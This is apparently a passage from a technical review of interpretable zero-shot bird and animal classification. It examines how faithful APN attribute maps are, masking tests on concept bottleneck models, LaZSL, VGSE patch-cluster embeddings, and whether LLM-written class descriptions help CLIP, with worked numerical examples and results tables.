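A small example shows how much the two maps can differ. In the 2 × 2 grid used earlier to explain the prototypes, the similarity map for "yellow belly" peaked at the bottom left, at 0.80. Suppose V gives "yellow belly" a weight of 1 on the first channel and 0 on the second. The CAM values are then 0.2 and 0.5 in the top row and 1.0 and 0.3 in the bottom row, with an average of 0.5. Half of that average comes from the other three locations, but a user relying on the similarity map would look only at the bottom left.

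Students in the user studies found the base module's CAM maps hard to read, but those maps do break down the base module's class score. The same calculation would work for the V of a trained APN, although Xu and colleagues show CAM maps only for the base module trained on its own.

In the 2022 model, the attribute maps affect the predicted class only through the zoom-in module's crop. If the crop contains the whole bird, the maps for yellow belly and black crown have the same effect on the decision because both parts are inside it, so the crop can't show which attribute favoured the oriole class.

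The best defense of the APN is that its maps and classifier share image features, which Xu and colleagues trained for both at once. Adding the prototype module and its losses raised accuracy on CUB by 2.0 points, which suggests that the classifier benefits somewhat.

But this argument is about the features in general. It doesn't show that the classifier used the belly in a particular photograph, or gave it the importance the map implies. The ablation results suggest at most a loose connection between the maps and the decisions. Adding the decorrelation loss raised PCP by 13.8 points and accuracy on CUB by 0.3, so the maps improved greatly while the classifier was right about as often as before. A direct test would be to cover the belly and see whether the score of the yellow-bellied classes falls, but neither paper reports one.

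### Masking tests on concept bottleneck models

Researchers have run such tests on concept bottleneck models, which are meant to predict the class from predicted attributes. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, check whether a map overlaps the annotated region and also delete that region to see whether the attribute's score falls. If the score stays high, the model must be getting its information from elsewhere, even if the map looks right.

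In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out one body part at a time in CUB photographs. Covering the relevant part changed an attribute's predicted value by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a blacked-out tail. Raman and colleagues explain that it infers the tail's colour from the head or body, which is a reasonable way to guess for a bird but makes the explanation misleading. The predictions of three newer variants changed even less, by between 0.007 and 0.053 for either kind of mask.

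The audit by Saralajew and colleagues is closer to the APN. One of their models compares a learned vector for each attribute with the features at every location and takes the maximum, as the APN's prototype module does. Unlike in the APN, the features at each location depend only on a 33 × 33 pixel patch of the 224 × 224 image, so the position of a peak identifies exactly which pixels produced the score.

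They trained one version of this model on class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species, and another on labels for each image. They then counted how often the peak was within about 34 pixels of the correct part.

| Peak near the right part | Head | Body | Wing | Tail | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level labels | 80% | 18% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| Image-level labels | 59% | 46% | 39% | 8% | 4% |

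With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail attributes mostly from the head. The head is the easiest place to recognize a species, and once a model recognizes the species, it can get all the class-level labels right without using the other parts. The researchers confirmed this with a blurring test, in which blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's attributes by only 0.135.

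Saralajew and colleagues also tested something close to the reviewer's question about black backs. For pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, they checked whether the peak was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, where chance is 50%.

The concept embedding model, a second model in the audit, also resembles the APN in that its decisions use internal information that its displayed attribute scores leave out. Blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader could not have learned from the scores why the species changed.

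None of these studies tested the APN. Like the models they did test, it learns from class-level attributes, so training also rewards it for recognizing the species and inferring the rest of the attributes. Unlike those models, it has a decorrelation loss to counter this, and its PCP of 67.8% on the breast and 55.9% on the belly shows that its maps don't all fall on the head.

In an ordinary ResNet, each location in the feature grid draws on most or all of the image, so a bright spot on the belly can reflect information from the head. PCP can't detect this. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet50 with the network limited to small patches, their accuracy at predicting species from the attribute scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the information about species in the scores had come from outside the local patch, although the change of network may have had other effects.

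### Scoring classes from the matches

LaZSL builds the class score directly from matches between image regions and attributes. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model*, designed it to work with CLIP without any further training. GPT-3 lists attributes for each class, and LaZSL cuts the photograph into 60 to 90 random crops. CLIP converts each crop and attribute into a vector, and LaZSL drops the crops that are less similar than average to the whole image. It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, to distribute a fixed amount of weight over the pairs of crops and attributes. More similar pairs tend to get more weight. The score of a class is

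Score(y) = Σ Tᵢⱼ · simᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight of crop i and attribute j, and simᵢⱼ is their similarity. Each pair's contribution can be read off the sum, so a list of the strongest matches is a breakdown of the decision itself. With one version of CLIP, the matching step raised accuracy on CUB from 57.8% to 59.0%, and the full method reached 60.3%. These figures are not comparable with the APN's, since CLIP's training images may well include the test species.

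LaZSL's breakdown still needs careful reading. Only 80% of the similarity is local, and the other 20% comes from comparing the attribute with the whole image. The crops are large, at least 60% of the image's shorter side, so one that matches "black wings" may contain most of the bird. Because LaZSL also gives every attribute the same total weight, it matches even an attribute missing from the photograph to some crop.

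The biggest problem is that CLIP receives each attribute in a sentence that also names the class, like "A photo of a Scott Oriole, which has a yellow belly". A crop can match this sentence because it looks like a Scott Oriole, whatever the colour of the bird's belly. Chen and colleagues illustrate the matches with examples but report no masking test, so it is unclear how much the attributes contribute beyond the class name.

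## Building class embeddings from image patches with VGSE

VGSE (visually-grounded semantic embeddings) replaces the human-written class embeddings that the APN learns from. It needs labelled photographs of the seen classes and a word2vec vector for every class name, seen or unseen. From these it builds an embedding with 150 entries for each class. Each entry corresponds to a patch cluster, a group of similar-looking image regions such as horns or spotted fur.

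### Describing the seen classes

Xu and colleagues first divide each photograph into about nine regions with watershed segmentation, an algorithm that needs no training and grows regions from starting points until they meet. They crop the smallest rectangle around each region, so a patch might contain a whole head. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet computes features for each patch, and an added layer turns the features into 150 probabilities, one per cluster.

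Four losses train the network. The clustering loss takes a patch and one of its neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar features, and penalizes them for landing in different clusters:

Clustering loss = −log(a · b)

Here a and b are the two lists of cluster probabilities. With only two clusters, a patch with (0.9, 0.1) and a neighbour with (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If the neighbour had (0.1, 0.9), the loss would be 1.71.

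The network could bring this loss to zero by putting every patch in the same cluster. The entropy loss prevents this by summing āₖ log āₖ over all clusters, where āₖ is the average probability of cluster k across all patches. The sum is 0 if all patches are in one cluster and −5.01 if they are spread evenly over all 150, so minimizing it spreads them out.

The other two losses make the clusters useful for recognizing classes. The class-discrimination loss uses a layer that predicts the photograph's class from the patch's cluster probabilities. The word2vec-regression loss uses another layer that predicts the word2vec vector of the class name from the same probabilities. This encourages related classes to share clusters, so that a horse has more in common with a deer than with a dolphin. The entropy loss has a weight of 5 in the total, and the others have a weight of 1.

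After training, Xu and colleagues average the probabilities over the patches of each photograph, then over all photographs of a class. If one of nine patches in a deer photograph has a probability of 0.9 for the horns cluster and the rest have 0, the photograph scores 0.1 for horns.

### Inferring the unseen classes

VGSE has no photographs of unseen classes to average, so it builds their embeddings by combining those of seen classes, using word2vec to set the weights. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

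The weighted average uses the five seen classes whose word vectors are closest to that of the unseen class. Each gets a weight of exp(−5 × distance), so a class at a distance of 0.2 has a weight of 0.37 and one at 0.4 has a weight of 0.14.

The other method, similarity matrix optimization (SMO), considers all the seen classes at once. It looks for the weights rᵢ that best reproduce the unseen class's word vector w from the word vectors wᵢ of the seen classes:

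Minimize ‖w − Σ rᵢ wᵢ‖, with the weights adding up to 1

It then applies the same weights to the patch-cluster embeddings. Suppose antelope, cow and deer are the only seen classes and word vectors have two entries. With the invented numbers below, weights of 0.2 for antelope, 0.5 for cow and 0.3 for deer reproduce the word vector of "sheep" exactly, and these weights give the last row.

| | Word vector | Horns | Brown fur | Woolly coat |
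|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Cow | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Deer | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sheep (inferred) | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The sheep's score for horns is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.06. Its score for a woolly coat is only 0.01, although the word vectors match perfectly, because none of the three seen animals is woolly and any average of their scores is therefore low.

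On AWA2 and CUB, Xu and colleagues allow weights as low as −1, so SMO can subtract one class from another. They justify this with word2vec arithmetic, in which king − man + woman is close to queen, and assume that patch-cluster embeddings behave the same way. Subtraction can take a score beyond the range of the seen classes, but the result is still only a combination of those classes' embeddings.

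*CAST* analyses a similar limit in a method that uses a linear map to convert text vectors into classifier weights. If part of an unseen class's text vector can't be reproduced by combining the text vectors of seen classes, that part has no effect on the weights. Across four datasets, accuracy was lower where this part was larger. SMO also discards the part it can't reproduce, and the sheep example shows that SMO's result can be wrong even when there is nothing to discard.

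### What each choice contributes

Xu and colleagues measured plain ZSL accuracy with SJE as the classifier. All rows except the first and last use SMO.

| | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec used directly | 53.7 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| VGSE, clustering and entropy losses | 56.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 |
| + class-discrimination loss | 61.2 | 23.7 | 30.5 |
| + word2vec-regression loss | 62.4 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
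| All losses, weighted average | 57.7 | 25.8 | 35.3 |

Grouping patches by appearance alone is hardly better than using word2vec directly, and on SUN it is no better. Most of the improvement on AWA2 and CUB comes from the class labels, while the largest gain on SUN comes from word2vec regression. SMO beats the weighted average by 4.7 points on AWA2 but by half a point or less on CUB and SUN. Xu and colleagues suggest that five neighbours are enough when classes look alike, as bird species do.

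Patch shape matters most on AWA2, where replacing the watershed regions with a regular 3 × 3 grid lowers accuracy by 8.2 points to about 54%, close to word2vec alone. A grid often cuts through a head or a leg. The drop is much smaller on CUB (1.9 points) and SUN (1.4). Using the whole image as a single patch also lowers accuracy, as does cutting it into 128 pieces, which gives 58.7% on AWA2.

The number of clusters has a smaller effect up to a point. On AWA2, accuracy rises from 58.4% with 50 clusters to 62.5% with 200, then falls as the number grows toward 3,000. With so many clusters, each tends to contain patches from a single class, so it is little help in describing a new class.

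An oracle test shows that this drop comes from inferring an unseen class's embedding from other classes. Xu and colleagues gave the network photographs of the unseen classes, which are normally withheld, and computed their embeddings directly. Accuracy then stayed about the same however many clusters there were, so even the narrow clusters can describe an unseen animal well enough when the network has photographs of it. In *Supplementary Material for VGSE*, Xu, Xian and colleagues identify the inference step as the method's main limitation, since the result depends heavily on how well the outside knowledge captures visual relations between classes.

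### Gains over word2vec

VGSE with SMO improved on word2vec in all of Xu and colleagues' 14 comparisons, which covered five classifiers. Two of the classifiers, CADA-VAE and f-VAEGAN-D2, are generative methods. The first figure in each pair is for word2vec.

| Classifier | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADA-VAE | 49.0 → 52.7 | 22.5 → 24.8 | 37.8 → 40.3 |
| f-VAEGAN-D2 | 58.4 → 61.3 | 32.7 → 35.0 | 39.6 → 41.1 |
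| SJE | 53.7 → 62.4 | 14.4 → 26.1 | 26.3 → 35.8 |
| GEM-ZSL | 50.2 → 58.0 | 25.7 → 29.1 | – |
| APN | 59.6 → 64.0 | 22.7 → 28.9 | 23.6 → 38.1 |

The generative methods gain less, between 1.5 and 3.7 points. The largest gain, 14.5 points for the APN on SUN, is probably overstated, because the APN journal paper from the same year reports better word2vec results, 32.1% on SUN and 27.7% on CUB. Against those baselines, VGSE's lead would be 6.0 points on SUN and 1.2 on CUB, although the two papers may have used different settings.

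The VGSE paper misreports one GZSL result, the harmonic mean H for SJE on CUB. It gives 28.3, a gain of 10.3 points over word2vec's 18.0, but the supplement lists 24.3 for the same experiment. Both give an accuracy of 16.4% on unseen classes and 44.7% on seen ones, so H = 2 × 16.4 × 44.7 / (16.4 + 44.7) = 24.0, and the gain is about 6 points.

### Comparison with human attributes

On AWA2, SJE scores 62.4% with VGSE embeddings, nearly matching the 62.8% it scores with human attributes. On CUB, it scores 26.1% with VGSE and 56.4% with attributes. VGSE depends on word2vec for every unseen species, and word2vec is poor at telling similar birds apart.

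Xu and colleagues also conclude that VGSE can improve on human attributes, but this holds only when the attributes replace word2vec in working out how the classes are related. Accuracy then reaches 66.7% on AWA2 and 56.8% on CUB, 3.9 and 0.4 points higher than when the attributes are used directly. This version saves no annotation because it needs attribute scores for every class, including the unseen ones.

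The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that VGSE's weak point is its use of word vectors to relate classes. Switching the source of class relations from word2vec to human attributes raises accuracy on CUB by 30.7 points. GloVe, another set of word vectors learned from text, does worse than word2vec on AWA2, with 46.5% accuracy.

Later methods get more information from text by using whole documents. *I2DFormer* (2022) takes encyclopedia articles of about 400 words per class and learns which words match which parts of the seen classes' images. It also retested Xu and colleagues' released VGSE embeddings with image features from a vision transformer. VGSE scored 69.6% on AWA2 and 37.1% on CUB, compared with 76.4% and 45.4% for I2DFormer. *I2MVFormer* (2022) added three descriptions of each class written by the language model PaLM and reached 79.6% and 51.1%. The descriptions alone gave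 76.4% and 47.8%.

Even 51.1% on CUB is far below the 76.8% that a plain vision transformer reached with human attributes, though the training differed. *Discriminative Image Generation with Diffusion Models for Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) reaches 69.7% without any attributes. It uses Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images of each unseen species and trains a classifier on them. But Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images from the web, which may well include the "unseen" birds.

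### Whether people can interpret the clusters

To test whether people found the clusters meaningful, Xu and colleagues picked 50 of the AWA2 clusters at random and showed five postgraduate students 30 images from the centre of each. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a consistent visual property and whether they conveyed a consistent meaning. Ratings above 3 counted as agreement. Agreement was 88.5% for visual consistency and 87.0% for meaning, compared with 71.5% and 71.0% for clusters from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

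The difference is large, but the number of ratings is unclear. Fifty clusters rated by five students would give 250 ratings per question, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 250, while all of them do out of 200. The images came from the cluster centres, where patches are most alike, so the study doesn't show how coherent the clusters are further from their centres.

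The students then named what they saw, such as "white fur", "horns" and "stout legs", which took each of them less than an hour. This is much less work than ordinary annotation, but the names come after training. Each name is one person's summary of 30 pictures, and nobody checked whether it also fits the other patches that determine the class scores.

Some clusters show the background. One AWA2 cluster contains caged animals, mostly hamsters and rats, and some CUB clusters contain pine trees or water. Xu and colleagues regard these as useful information about the class, since some birds live near water. But cages have more to do with where people photograph hamsters than with what hamsters look like, and a classifier that relies on them could fail on a hamster outdoors. One SUN cluster mixes windows with fences because both form grids.

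The profile of an unseen class is even harder to use as an explanation. The deer's score for horns comes from photographs of deer, but the sheep's score comes from the scores of other animals and the similarity of their names to "sheep". If the classifier picks "sheep" partly because of that score, the explanation depends on a guess made without any pictures of sheep. SJE also projects features of the whole test image into the 150 dimensions, so a high value for horns may not come from a patch with horns in it.

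### Descriptions written by language models

DCLIP, a method by Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, gives CLIP the same kind of sentences as LaZSL does. Each sentence combines a class name with a feature listed by GPT-3, such as "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". The score for a class is the average similarity between the image and that class's sentences.

Roth, Kim and colleagues, with Akata as last author, tested whether the descriptions themselves caused the improvement in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023). Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name but replaces each description with random words or characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". Over eight datasets, plain CLIP averaged 57.34%, DCLIP 58.56% and WaffleCLIP 58.57%. On CUB, the figures were 51.28%, 52.47% and 52.38%.

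Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each sentence gives a slightly different vector for the class name, and the average is more reliable than any one of them. Consistent with this, scoring a class by its single best-matching description instead of the average lowered accuracy over eleven datasets from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. When they swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, so that each bird in CUB had another bird's descriptions, accuracy on CUB stayed at 52.5%.

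The descriptions still mattered on some datasets. Swapping the lists lowered the eight-dataset average to 55.03%, so wrong descriptions can hurt results where the classes differ more. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the random words, with a broad category such as "bird" in every sentence, raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%.

Later work mostly confirms that most of the accuracy comes from the class name. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) removed the name from the descriptions, and accuracy on CUB fell from 52.9% to 15.1% with long descriptions and from 51.5% to 3.7% with short ones. Random guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found losses of up to 40.5 points on general photographs when it removed the names, but only small ones when it changed the adjectives.

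Baron and colleagues traced part of the problem to CLIP. They tested whether it could pick the right description of a bird's part from six options, such as "a bird with red wings" among versions naming other colours. It was right 38% of the time for colour and 23% for shape, where guessing gives 17%. GPT-4's vision model scored 72% for colour and 81% for shape, so the images contain the information. However, GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions that counted as correct, which may have raised its scores somewhat.

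Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, argue that well-chosen descriptions do help. For each test image, their method takes the three classes that CLIP ranks highest by class name, then picks the descriptions that best separate those three on labelled sample images. With class names included, it reached 55.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 52.6% for DCLIP and 52.4% for WaffleCLIP. The method is not zero-shot, because it uses labelled images of the test classes.

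Their most striking result needs the same caution. When the final score used no class names, the selected descriptions reached 41.5% on CUB, while the descriptions chosen by the language model reached 3.5%. But class names had already been used to make the shortlist of three, and a random pick from a shortlist that always included the right bird would be correct a third of the time. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.4%, about one in 200, which suggests that the comparison results were computed without a shortlist.

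Accuracy may also be too crude a measure to separate good descriptions from noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names and represented each image by its similarity to every description. They then checked whether images with similar representations were also close according to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. Real descriptions matched DINOv2 better than WaffleCLIP's random ones, even where the two had similar accuracy, so the real descriptions do capture something about how the images look. Using this to improve classification remains difficult. On satellite and aerial images, *Beyond Templates* (2026) found no consistent gain from descriptions written by the language model LLaMA-3.1 over simple sentence templates written for the domain.
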